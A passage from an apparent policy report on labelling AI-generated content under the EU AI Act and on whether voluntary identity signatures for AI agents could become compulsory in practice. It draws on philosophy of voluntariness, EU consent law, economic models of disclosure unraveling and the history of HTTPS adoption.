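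To help companies comply, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June. It calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on the view that no single technique is good enough. Text remains a problem, and the law firm PLMJ notes that the code describes logging, where a company records what its system produced, as more suitable for text but not sufficient on its own.

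About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must mark AI-generated content either way. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information, and it is advised to compare its measures with those in the code. It may therefore have to work through the code's requirements anyway.

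### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

Governments began moving toward mandatory labels before companies made the White House pledges. The European Commission proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, required labels on some AI-generated content six months before the pledges. China's 2025 measures put those requirements into practice.

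The pledges may have had more influence on hidden marks. Negotiators added the duty to make output machine-detectable to the AI Act late in 2023, and California's bill dates from January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*. Both came after the pledges, but this is weak evidence that the pledges caused them, since worry about deepfakes could explain both the pledges and the laws. AB 853 later delayed the start of California's law to match the EU's date, which suggests that governments were also watching one another.

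There is better evidence that companies developed the tools voluntarily before the law required them. Google announced SynthID for a limited group of customers five weeks after the pledges, so it had probably begun the work before them. By the time the European duty took effect, SynthID had been in use for almost three years. The trade body IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, observes in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) that C2PA is the only standard that meets the code's metadata criteria, although the code doesn't name it. Companies had already adopted C2PA by choice, and it became the obvious way to satisfy the legal duty.

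Article 50 strengthens this connection. It requires marks to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and under the guidelines, a company need not use a technique that isn't yet available. When one company develops a better watermark and others adopt it, the legal standard can rise for everyone. Something similar could happen with signed requests if a government required agents to identify themselves.

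Companies that already have watermarking and provenance tools benefit from this. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented Google's signature as a continuation of its work on C2PA and SynthID. Google would have found it harder to sign a code that favoured another method.

### Open-weight models

Compliance is hardest for people who publish or build on open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. With the green list, separate software adds the bonus while the model writes, so someone who runs the model at home can leave that software out.

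One answer is to train the watermark into the model's weights. The first draft of the EU code suggested this in December 2025, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), and the final version still recommends building watermarks into models. But users can retrain an open-weight model, which may weaken such a watermark. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, wanted the second draft to be stronger on open-weight models. It also objected that the draft's main route to compliance didn't mention privacy.

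European law puts most of the burden on whoever turns a model into a product. Publishing a model on its own doesn't trigger Article 50, but offering a chatbot built on it does, even if the chatbot is free and open source. The chatbot's maker may rely on marks that the model's developer has built in, but is still responsible if they don't work. A start-up that uses an unmarked model has to add its own marks and provide a way to detect them. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two well-known publishers of open-weight models, have signed the code, so at least some such publishers expect to be able to comply with it.

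From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. A volunteer who publishes an image generator may have too few users for the Act to apply directly, but may still have to add the disclosures to keep it on a popular download site.

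## When a voluntary scheme is compulsory in practice

The volunteer with the image generator has little choice about adding disclosures if most people find such software through a few download sites. Services could put similar pressure on agents without an ID, even if no law mentioned agent IDs. It helps to separate four stages:

| Stage | What happens to an agent without an ID | Example with an airline |
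|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Services treat it like any other agent | It sees the same fares and buys on the same terms |
| Choice with a penalty | It loses time, money or convenience, but an acceptable alternative remains | It pays 2 euros more, or its user finishes the booking by hand |
| Compulsory in practice | No law requires an ID, but every way of doing without one is unacceptable | Every airline on the route turns it away, and its user has no other way to book |
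| Required by law | Operating or admitting it is illegal | The airline must refuse it |

A scheme can move from one stage to the next, for example because some operators disclose and those that don't start to look bad. It can also skip a stage, move back, or be at different stages for different people. The line between a penalty and compulsion in practice is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what counts as an acceptable alternative.

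### What makes an alternative unacceptable

Political philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with dangerous, badly paid jobs. Olsaretti (2004) argues in *The free market, force and choice* that people can choose non-voluntarily even when nobody coerces them. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe the alternatives are unacceptable.

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) retells two examples. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she stays non-voluntarily because it lies in a desert that she would not survive crossing. Wendy can't leave her city because it has an impenetrable fence around it, but she likes living there and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is unfree. An operator is in Daisy's position if its agent may legally go without an ID but every useful site is closed to agents that don't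 have one.

Wendy's case shows why the number of operators that sign their requests is weak evidence of compulsion. A company like Meta might sign even if every website accepted unsigned agents. Judging a scheme requires asking what would happen to an operator that wanted to refuse. Operators' beliefs matter too, because a mistaken belief can make a choice non-voluntary. In another of Colburn's examples, a bank manager is forced to open the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. Similarly, operators could feel forced to sign by a false rumour that shops turn unsigned agents away, and correcting the rumour would be enough to free them.

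The standard for "unacceptable" is objective, so a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink isn't forced to drink it. Going without food, water or shelter clearly counts, but few disputes over agent IDs will involve that. Colburn's threshold, a loss greater than one could reasonably expect a person to bear, is more useful here. Each alternative also has to be unacceptable on its own merits, so a very attractive offer doesn't make the other options unacceptable. This requirement answers part of a complaint in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, which reads Olsaretti as treating an offer too good to refuse as a kind of force. The article also objects that her call for a "sufficient range of options" doesn't specify how many are sufficient, and that problem remains.

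Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about choices people make for moral reasons. Suppose a volunteer accepts an ID only because a stranger would otherwise go without medicine. Colburn would call this voluntary, since refusing would do the volunteer no serious harm. Olsaretti argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), a reply to Colburn, that the moral character of the options should count as well. This could matter for operators who serve vulnerable people.

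The theory also needs some adapting because it concerns people, and most operators are companies, which have no well-being to lose. A reasonable substitute test is whether the company could stay in its line of business without the ID.

Compulsion in practice is not necessarily wrong. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, imagines a union that negotiates better pay and conditions under a contract that makes every worker pay dues. A worker with no acceptable alternative to the job pays the dues non-voluntarily by Olsaretti's definition, but many people would still think the contract is good. An ID that is compulsory in practice might be justified the same way if it kept fraudsters out of pensioners' bank accounts, but its supporters could no longer defend it by saying that nobody has to join.

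### Where European law draws the line

EU data-protection law has a stricter test. When a company relies on someone's consent to use their personal data, the person must have "freely given" it. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) applies this to large platforms that make people accept tracking for advertising or pay a fee. The EDPB, the European Data Protection Board, promotes consistent application of the law across Europe. It looks mainly at four things:

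- whether refusing does the person any harm;
- whether the company has much more power than the person;
- whether the company demands consent for something that the service doesn't need;
- whether people can accept one use of their data and refuse another.

Consent has to meet every condition, and the company has to be able to prove that it does. If an airline won't show fares until the agent hands over the traveller's email address and agrees to marketing, the consent would probably be invalid, because the airline doesn't need the address to show a fare and has bundled two uses. Under Olsaretti's test, the consent would count as voluntary if the traveller could easily use another airline.

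The EDPB also sets a lower bar for harm. Its examples are parents who would miss news of their children's activities if they left a platform, and people who would lose professional contacts. It concludes that offering a choice only between tracking and a fee will fail in most cases, and urges platforms to consider a free version without advertising based on tracking. The EU's General Court has since dismissed Meta's challenge to the opinion, according to CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta’s challenge to EDPB’s ‘consent or pay’ opinion*. For agent IDs, the test matters mainly where the ID reveals something about a person, so it offers little to a company that objects to naming itself.

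The strictest meaning of "voluntary" is in the EU's law on digital identity wallets, which are apps for proving who you are. Under Article 5a(15), published on EUR-Lex, nobody may restrict or disadvantage people who don't use a wallet in their access to services, work or business. Other existing means of identification must also remain available. A 2-euro surcharge for not using the wallet would break this rule, although using the wallet would probably still be voluntary on Olsaretti's account. Keeping other means available helps people who prefer a different form of identification more than people who would rather show none.

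These rules protect the person who refuses, but EU law can also restrain the body that runs a scheme, as the European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) explains. DVGW, a private German association, certified copper fittings for water pipes. A manufacturer could ask an independent expert for a report instead, but the EU's Court of Justice found that the cost and paperwork made this "of little or no practical use". Almost all customers bought certified fittings. The Court concluded that DVGW in reality controlled entry to the market, and applied the EU's rules on free movement of goods to it.

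This comes close to a legal finding that a voluntary scheme was compulsory in practice, but it may not extend to agent IDs. German law treated DVGW-certified fittings as compliant, and the ruling might not cover an ID scheme without similar legal backing. The blog also asks whether the result would have changed if some customers had ignored the certificate, or if the expert's report had been easier to get.

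### Four questions and some hard cases

A reader can place a scheme by asking:

1. What can someone who refuses the ID still do?
2. How much extra time, money or exposure does refusing cost?
3. Is there a comparable alternative that the refuser can realistically use?
4. Who decides: one service, a supplier that filters traffic for many services, or a payment network?

The questions apply only where an ID would make a difference. United Airlines' ban on bookings by agents is not an ID requirement, because an agent that signs its requests is still banned.

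Suppose an airline answers unsigned agents only once every ten seconds. An agent that needs six pages finishes in about a minute. An agent comparing 3,000 fares needs more than eight hours, and some of the fares will have changed by then. The limit is a small penalty for a traveller, but it may make signing compulsory in practice for a price-comparison business that can't get the fares elsewhere.

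One CAPTCHA per booking is a nuisance, but one on every page would require the user to stay with the agent throughout. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) describes agents that often need a human to step in. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a browser that signs agents' requests. Most users could give up and book by hand, which is usually an acceptable alternative. The agent's operator has a bigger problem, because it is selling a way to avoid that work.

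If an airline charges 2 euros more on an 80-euro ticket when the user's agent has no ID, that is a penalty, but charging 200 euros more may be compulsion if no other airline flies the route and the user can't book by hand. The airline could also present the difference as a discount for agents with an ID. Colburn's rule helps here because it focuses on what the refuser pays. If the refuser still pays 80 euros and everyone else pays 40, the old option is as acceptable as before. If the airline first raises the fare to 280 euros and then offers a 200-euro discount, it has imposed a 200-euro surcharge on those who refuse.

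If an agent needs an ID only for payments, it can still find a flight without one and leave the traveller to pay. This is a minor inconvenience for the traveller, but an operator whose agent buys things while people sleep can't offer its product at all without an ID. It is clearest to call such an ID compulsory in practice for automated payments only.

An employer that puts IDs on its own agents demands little of its staff, unless each ID names the employee who uses the agent so that the employer can track that person's work. The UK's privacy regulator dealt with a similar imbalance of power between employer and staff at Serco Leisure, which used face scans, and fingerprints at two sites, to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. ICO (2024) found that the company had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and had not proactively offered an alternative, although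 ID cards or fobs were available. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the company's procedures also threatened staff who refused with disciplinary action. The regulator ordered Serco to stop the scans and destroy data it had no legal duty to keep. On Olsaretti's account, it would also matter whether an employee could easily find similar work elsewhere. An employer using agent IDs might be able to offer staff an alternative in the form of an ID that names only the employer.

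### How partial requirements add up

Each of these cases involves one organisation, but agents often need several. Suppose an agent without an ID is arranging a trip that requires a flight, a hotel, a train, insurance and a museum ticket. Each service admits unsigned agents 90% of the time, and the five decisions are independent. The chance that the agent gets everything is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The agent therefore fails on about two trips in five, although each service admits it nine times out of ten. With ten services, the chance of success falls to about 35%. In general, the chance of success is pⁿ, where p is the chance that one service admits the agent and n is the number of services.

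The result changes if the refusals are correlated. If all five services use the same filter with the same rule, they all admit the agent or all refuse it, so the trip succeeds 90% of the time. If only two of them share a filter, there are four independent decisions, and the trip succeeds about 66% of the time.

Correlation seems to help unsigned agents in this calculation because it allows no second attempts. When decisions are independent, an agent that one hotel site refuses can try another, and the chance that both refuse is only 1%. With two suitable services for every step, the trip succeeds about 95% of the time. If all ten services share a filter, the second hotel site refuses whenever the first does, and the success rate stays at 90%. The failures may also fall on the same agents every time. Correlated refusals can therefore take away the alternatives that kept the scheme voluntary,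 whereas an independent refusal is usually only a penalty because the agent can go elsewhere.

One supplier's settings can lead many sites to refuse the same agents. In November 2025, AWS announced that its web filter would by default admit AI agents that it could verify through Web Bot Auth (AWS, 2025). The filter's AI category had blocked unverified bots before then. All sites that use this category and keep the default will treat an unsigned agent the same way, without their owners having made a decision about agent IDs. Refusals across the whole web will be less uniform, since other suppliers can set other rules.

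### Function creep, popularity and winning standards

Compulsion in practice differs from function creep, the spread of a system to purposes beyond its original ones. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term more narrowly, as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change must be one of kind, and people must be able to miss it while it happens. If services introduced agent IDs to report malfunctioning agents and gradually began using them to set prices, that would be function creep, even if every operator remained free to refuse. An ID that every bank required for payments and used only for payments would be compulsory in practice without function creep.

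The AI Now Institute argues that function creep, in which a system is put to new uses, is a normal part of how algorithmic systems work and not an exception. If so, anyone judging an ID scheme should consider what services could do with the data as well as the scheme's stated purpose.

An ID scheme stays voluntary even if 95% of agents join, as long as services treat the rest equally well. It can become compulsory in practice if so few people use the alternative that services stop maintaining it.

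A technical standard can also prevail over its rivals without becoming compulsory. When the IETF group adopted signed requests instead of Rescorla and Barnes's anonymous design, it influenced which kind of ID agents would carry but didn't oblige any agent to carry one. The decision still matters to an operator that is willing to prove its agent belongs to an approved group but not to reveal its address. If services accept only signed requests, that operator has to choose between revealing more than it wants to and showing no ID.

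A scheme can spread in three ways, which need not happen together. More people may have to join, as when a rule for crawlers is extended to personal agents. People may need the ID for more things, as happened with India's identity number, Aadhaar. Or the ID may reveal more, for example by adding a code for the individual user to the operator's address. Operators and users may easily overlook this last change, because the agent still gets into the same sites.

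## The argument that voluntary agent IDs become compulsory

A voluntary ID scheme can become compulsory in practice without anyone planning it. Chan and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2024 paper that proposed agent IDs. If agents with IDs dealt mostly with each other, agents without them could be at a severe disadvantage, and users "may have no choice but to submit" to drawbacks such as tracking.

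They only sketch how this would happen. A fuller version of the argument has five premises, in which "signing" stands for showing any ID that a service can check:

1. Harmless operators sign sooner than abusive ones.
2. Services then treat unsigned agents worse.
3. A few intermediaries apply one rule to many services.
4. Operators and users who refuse have no acceptable alternative.
5. Governments turn the common practice into law.

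The first four premises are enough to make IDs compulsory in practice, and the fifth adds a legal duty. Long chains like this are often weaker than they look. If the first four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But they aren't independent. For example, services have more reason to distrust unsigned agents once the harmless ones have signed. The chance that all four are true therefore depends on how likely each premise is if the earlier ones hold.

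### Who could press for IDs

An ID mainly helps whoever checks it, so operators may need a reason to show one. Chan and colleagues describe three groups that could give them that reason.

Governments could order banks and other services with a large impact to obtain an ID from any agent they deal with, at least for large transactions. Governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions.

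Services could build plugins (software connections made for AI systems) that work only with an ID. In 2024 agents had trouble with ordinary web pages, so a more reliable plugin was attractive. Plugins become less attractive as agents get better at using pages built for people, and Chan and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that the chance to steer agents toward separate interfaces might not last. Anyone can also write a plugin that works without an ID. A service might therefore have to restrict access to the service itself, for instance by capping requests from visitors without an ID, or by giving visitors a CAPTCHA and requiring an ID from those who fail.

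The third group is everyone else who deals with agents. A large company could do less business with agents that have no ID. Software could also check IDs and reject risky contacts, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection.

Chan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of scam phone calls. A user's agent creates several sub-agents to make the calls, possibly through different operators. The phone company stores the sub-agents' IDs with its call records, and when victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. The police could instead ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time.

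The scammer could avoid all this by choosing an operator that doesn't issue IDs, or by running the agents at home. Chan and colleagues suggest that the phone company could respond by requiring an ID before it connects any calls. Criminals are the least likely to volunteer for IDs, so anyone who wants IDs mainly to catch criminals has a reason to favour a requirement from the start, even if nobody else has signed up.

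### Premise 1: harmless operators sign sooner

Signing lets services recognise operators with good reputations and block abusive ones, so harmless operators will plausibly sign first. Meta's early tests with Muse fit this pattern, though one company is not much evidence.

The best objection is that a badge of trust is most valuable to people who don't deserve it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe's privacy seal as an example of this adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the wrong members. A signature alone is easier to get than a privacy seal, since it takes only a domain and a pair of keys. Some harmless operators, such as a consumer group that checks prices as an anonymous shopper, also have good reasons never to sign.

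An issuer can partly address this by screening applicants and expelling those who cheat, as Visa and Mastercard can with their registries of shopping agents. The premise is therefore more convincing for schemes with registration than for Web Bot Auth alone. It requires only that harmless operators sign at a sufficiently higher rate than abusers, even if some harmless operators don't sign and some abusers do.

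### Premise 2: services treat unsigned agents worse

Economists use the term "unraveling" for the process by which silence comes to look bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked it out in 1981, and *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied it to personal data. The paper explains it with a standard example about a closed crate of oranges. The buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100. The seller doesn't have to reveal the number, but lying carries stiff penalties, and the buyer can count the oranges after delivery.

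A seller with a crate of 100 oranges will tell buyers the number, because they would otherwise assume the crate holds fewer and offer less. The fullest crate among the remaining silent sellers then holds 99, so its seller discloses the number too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the seller with a single orange has nothing to gain from disclosing.

Peppet's first real-life example is an American insurer that took up to 25% off the premiums of drivers who let a device monitor their driving. Peppet worries that once enough careful drivers have accepted, insurers will treat a refusal as an admission of bad driving. Giving people control over their own data doesn't solve this, because insurers can press them to hand the data over. An executive of a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everyone to opt in eventually, because opting out "puts more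 of a flag on you".

Something similar could happen to agents. Suppose a service gets 1,000 agent visits, of which 800 are harmless and 200 abusive. If no agents sign, an unsigned visit has a 20% chance of being abusive. If half the harmless agents sign and no abusive ones do, the chance rises to 33%, and if 90% of the harmless ones sign, it reaches 71%. Meunier and Major's position that a missing signature is not evidence of anything would then be hard to defend, because it is correct only if harmless and abusive agents sign at the same rate.

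But the comparison with oranges is imperfect, because the seller's statement reveals exactly what the buyer wants to know, whereas a signature doesn't show how the agent will behave.

#### Why unraveling can stop early

Even where the comparison fits, unraveling often stops partway. As Peppet notes, Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that the cost of disclosure can hold it back. Suppose that oranges sell for 1 euro each, a crate is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 100, and proving the number costs the seller 10 euros. If a seller stays silent, buyers pay the average value of all silent sellers' crates. When those crates hold between 1 and 20 oranges, each sells for 10.50 euros. A seller with 21 oranges discloses, because they would keep 11 euros after paying for proof, but a seller with 20 would keep only 10 euros and so stays silent. A fifth of sellers therefore never disclose, and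 if proof cost 50 euros, no seller would disclose.

Signing is a trivial burden for a large company, but it may be a substantial one for a volunteer who has to look after keys, or for an operator whose users would lose their privacy. Those operators may therefore decide not to sign, even if their agents are good.

Those who don't disclose can also be protected if others stay silent out of ignorance. A seller who hasn't counted the oranges in a crate usually can't prove that, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is uninformed or hiding a bad crate. Similarly, many operators may not have heard of signed requests yet, and a service can't tell them apart from operators with something to hide. This protection will weaken if common software for building agents starts to sign requests by default.

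The American salad dressing market showed another limit to this argument before nutrition labels became mandatory. Alan Mathios found that low-fat dressings consistently carried labels and fattier ones didn't. Shoppers could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fattier than the labelled ones, but they couldn't tell the fattiest dressings from the moderately fatty ones. Unsigned agents are similarly mixed, and a service that penalizes all of them will penalize many hobbyists along with the criminals.

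Some people also refuse to disclose information on principle. More than 700 American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. In a study of roughly 3,000 applicants, those with the highest scores disclosed them, but not everyone in the middle did. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores, perhaps because many in those groups considered the test unfair. Operators who care about anonymous browsing might likewise refuse to use agent IDs. Peppet doubts that norms against disclosure will protect information that is worth a lot of money.

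Unraveling also requires the other side to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so keeping quiet was often a sensible choice.

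Suppose, for example, that the information is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and senders want receivers to guess high. If receivers infer nothing from silence, they will guess 3, the average of all five numbers, whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 will then stay silent, so unraveling stops at 3, and receivers will guess 3 when the true average among silent senders is 1.5.

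But Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among players who did not get repeated feedback. Website operators do get it, because they can check their logs to see which unsigned visitors caused trouble, and a company that filters traffic for thousands of sites gets far more. Peppet expects insurers to draw the right conclusion when people withhold information, even where consumers wouldn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shoppers will ignore missing IDs than that services will.

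#### When blocking pays

Whether a service turns away agents it suspects also depends on how much business it would lose. Suppose the service gains 1 from each of the 800 harmless visits and loses 3 from each of the 200 abusive ones. It admits signed agents either way, so it only has to decide whether to admit unsigned ones.

| Harmless agents that sign | Abusive agents that sign | Value of admitting all unsigned agents |
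|---|---|---|
| None | None | 800 − 600 = 200 |
| 25% | None | 600 − 600 = 0 |
| 50% | None | 400 − 600 = −200 |
| 50% | 50% | 400 − 300 = 100 |
| 62.5% | 50% | 300 − 300 = 0 |

If no abusers sign, admitting unsigned agents pays until more than 25% of the harmless ones have signed. After that, the service does better by blocking everything unsigned, which gives the remaining harmless operators a strong reason to sign. If half the abusers sign too, the threshold rises to 62.5%. In general, if s is the share of harmless agents that sign and a is the share of abusive ones, blocking pays when

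s > 0.25 + 0.75a

If every abuser signs, blocking unsigned agents is never worthwhile. An ID can therefore be popular without putting much pressure on those who refuse it, as long as abusers use it too.

A service can also take a milder measure than blocking, such as slowing unsigned agents down. Suppose this prevents 80% of the abuse but loses 20% of the value of harmless visits. If no agents sign, the service would earn 640 − 120 = 520 by slowing them all down, compared with 200 by admitting them freely. If only harmless agents sign, blocking earns more than slowing only after over 81% of them have signed. A service may therefore penalize unsigned agents very early but refuse them outright very late, or never.

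The example so far assumes that only agents visit the service, but most websites also serve people, who don't sign anything. If the service also gets 10,000 human visits worth 1 each, its unsigned traffic is worth at least 10,000 − 600 = 9,400, even if every harmless agent has signed, so the service would always lose value by blocking everything unsigned.

The service needs a way to tell undeclared agents from people. Suppose half the harmless agents and none of the abusers have signed, and a detector flags 90% of the unsigned agents. Blocking the flagged visits turns away 360 harmless agents and 180 abusive ones. The service loses 360 and saves 540, a gain of 180. It also loses 1 for each person the detector wrongly flags. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the detector flags fewer than 180 of the 10,000 people, or 1.8%.

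A detector that caught every agent would raise this limit only to 2%. For this service, avoiding mistakes about people matters more than catching the last few agents. The service could reduce the harm from those mistakes by giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA. If nine out of ten flagged people solved it and stayed, the limit would rise to 18%, provided that agents failed the test. That assumption is doubtful, and Chan and colleagues already described CAPTCHAs as unreliable in 2025.

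More signing also lets the service tolerate more mistakes about people. If all 800 harmless agents signed, the flagged agents would all be abusive, and blocking them would save 540. The service could then wrongly turn away up to 5.4% of its human visitors and still benefit overall. Wider use of agent IDs could therefore shut out people who have never used an agent.

Whether services can make IDs compulsory therefore depends heavily on how well they can tell undeclared agents from people, which gets harder as agents get better at imitating people. An exception is a channel that no people use, such as one where a hotel's agent negotiates with travellers' agents. There is nobody to flag by mistake there, so the 25% threshold applies again. Chan and colleagues argue that a service that expects only agents can require IDs, but that one that also deals with older programs will find it harder, because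 those programs don't have IDs.

### Premise 3: a few intermediaries apply one rule to many services

Few shops could build a detector that wrongly flags fewer than 2% of people. Shops are more likely to buy one from a company that sees traffic on many sites, and that company's default settings, like AWS's, can become the rule on many of those sites.

However, intermediaries compete, and their customers can change the settings. An airline that loses bookings has a reason to change them. Intermediaries may also fail to agree on what counts as an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that one ID system might not recognise IDs from another, which could suit a dominant company that wanted to shut out rivals. They compare this to a restaurant that can't move its Yelp profile to Google. If no ID works everywhere, services that insist on a particular one will lose more harmless agents. But an operator who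 would rather have no ID may then need several.

Network effects could reduce the fragmentation. Something has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it, and an ID is useless if no services recognise it. Suppose signing costs an operator 30 a month, and each site that treats signed agents better is worth 1 a month to the operator. Signing is worthwhile once more than 30 sites do this. On a channel without people, sites have a reason to block unsigned agents only if more than 25% of harmless agents sign. If 10 sites treat signed agents better and 10% of agents sign, neither operators nor sites have a reason to continue. With 40 sites and 40% signing, both do, and others will follow. Economists call the move from the first situation to the second tipping. A large company can cause it by signing for millions of users or by switching on a default for thousands of sites.

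Voluntary IDs may also never spread widely enough to become compulsory. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send traffic, and the protocol doesn't verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down around the world. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version, partly because a network gains little by adopting it alone. The same inertia would make it hard to leave an ID scheme that had become standard and turned out to reveal too much.

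The premise is most plausible for payments, where an operator can't easily avoid the card networks. On the open web, its plausibility depends on how many sites keep the default settings.

### Premise 4: refusers have no acceptable alternative

An obvious objection to the argument is that people can still do things without an agent. In the example above, people bring the service far more value than agents do, so it will keep pages that people can use without an ID. Someone who objects to agent IDs can book a flight on those pages themselves, or try to have an unsigned agent use them undetected.

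This works for many users, though the detectors are meant to catch disguised agents. It does little for an operator whose product is supposed to save people from booking by hand. It also depends on what limits sites place on the pages for people. Chan and colleagues discuss separate channels for agents, which could be faster or allow more requests, and suggest that stricter limits on the human channel could push agents to use them. Such limits would hardly affect a person but could cripple a price-comparison agent. If the agent channel then required an ID, the human channel would still be open but wouldn't be much of an alternative for such an agent.

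People who run their own agents have no company to issue an ID for them. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that services might lock these users out or force them to rely on a commercial operator. They suggested a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, so that anyone could request an ID for an agent they run at home.

That would help people who want an ID and can't easily get one, but it could make matters worse for people who don't want one. If IDs are difficult to get, a service has to allow for harmless agents that lack them. If anyone can get one in a minute, there are fewer innocent explanations for not having one, so unraveling goes further. The orange sellers who stayed silent because proof cost 10 euros would no longer have that excuse if proof were free.

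### Premise 5: governments turn common practice into law

Governments want to be able to investigate fraud, and a law requiring IDs becomes easier to pass once most large operators already use them. Few companies would then have to change anything, and those that have paid for the technology may support a rule that makes their rivals pay too. The AI Act's marking rules are a similar case, since tools that companies had developed voluntarily became the obvious way to comply.

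But governments had begun to act on labels before companies made their pledges, and they may not wait for agent IDs to become common practice either. China and Estonia already have plans for them. A government may also see no need for a law if nearly every operator signs without one.

Lawmakers can also try to keep voluntary IDs from becoming compulsory, but this is difficult. Peppet distinguishes rules against asking for information, rules against disclosing it and rules against using it. Rules against asking tend to fail. If employers may not ask job applicants about marriage or plans for children, applicants whose answers would help them can still volunteer the information, and employers can draw conclusions about those who don't. Similarly, forbidding airlines to ask for agent IDs would achieve little if Meta's agent kept sending one.

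Rules against disclosure can work. American banks may not publicise the results of their official examinations, because if the healthy ones did, customers would abandon the weak ones. But forbidding agents to identify themselves would remove the benefits of IDs as well as the pressure to use them. A more promising approach is to restrict what services may do when an ID is missing, as the EU does with its digital identity wallets. A similar rule for agents would have to let services defend themselves against abuse, so it would be hard to prove that an airline had slowed an agent down because the agent had no ID rather than because it sent too many requests.

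### Conditions under which the argument holds

Agent IDs are likely to become compulsory in practice, with or without a law, where four conditions hold together:

- Signing is cheap for harmless operators and risky for abusive ones, so that the harmless sign at a clearly higher rate. In the example without human visitors, they have to exceed 25% plus three-quarters of the abusers' rate.
- The service can recognise undeclared agents with very few mistakes about people, or no people use the channel.
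- Blocking unsigned agents is clearly better for the service than slowing them down, and competing services follow the same rule.
- Doing the task by hand is not an acceptable substitute for the user, or would defeat the purpose of the operator's product.

Automated payments and dealings between agents come closest to meeting all four. An agent that reads public web pages can much more easily refuse to carry an ID, mainly because thousands of human visitors to those pages don't have one either.

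That protection could disappear if services can no longer tell agents from people, because they may then ask people to identify themselves. Chan and colleagues saw CAPTCHAs as a stopgap until better proofs of personhood were available. If services came to demand such a proof from every visitor without an agent ID, nobody could get in without one or the other.

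## Internet certificates and signatures that became required, and some that did not

Websites faced demands to identify themselves long before AI agents did. They have been able to get certificates since the mid-1990s. No general law requires them to have one, but Chrome now warns people before it opens a public site without a certificate. Bulk email, card payments, phone calls and Android apps have also acquired identity checks. DNSSEC, Do Not Track and Google's Web Environment Integrity had influential supporters but never became generally required.

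These eight systems were chosen for contrast, not at random. They show how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory or fail to, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### HTTPS: warnings that grew stronger

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops anyone between the browser and the site, such as the owner of a café's wifi network, from reading or changing a page. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and for about twenty years most certificates cost money and took some work to install. Banks and shops bought them, but most other sites didn't.

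In December 2015, Let's Encrypt began offering the public free certificates and software that requests and renews them automatically. An applicant only has to show control of the domain and doesn't have to give a name. Browser makers were also starting to discourage the use of HTTP. In January 2017 Chrome put a "Not secure" label on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

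*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted sites were introduced so close together that it is hard to tell which contributed more to the increase. They probably reinforced each other, since a warning is easier to justify when sites can get a certificate for free.

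After 2020 the share hardly rose. Since 2022 Chrome had offered an optional setting that asks for the user's permission before loading a site over HTTP, and Google decided to turn it on for everyone. The change was complete by 21 October 2026, according to DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They write that the label wasn't enough because people often overlook it and it never appears on a page that redirects at once to another. It also appears only after the browser has exposed the user's data.

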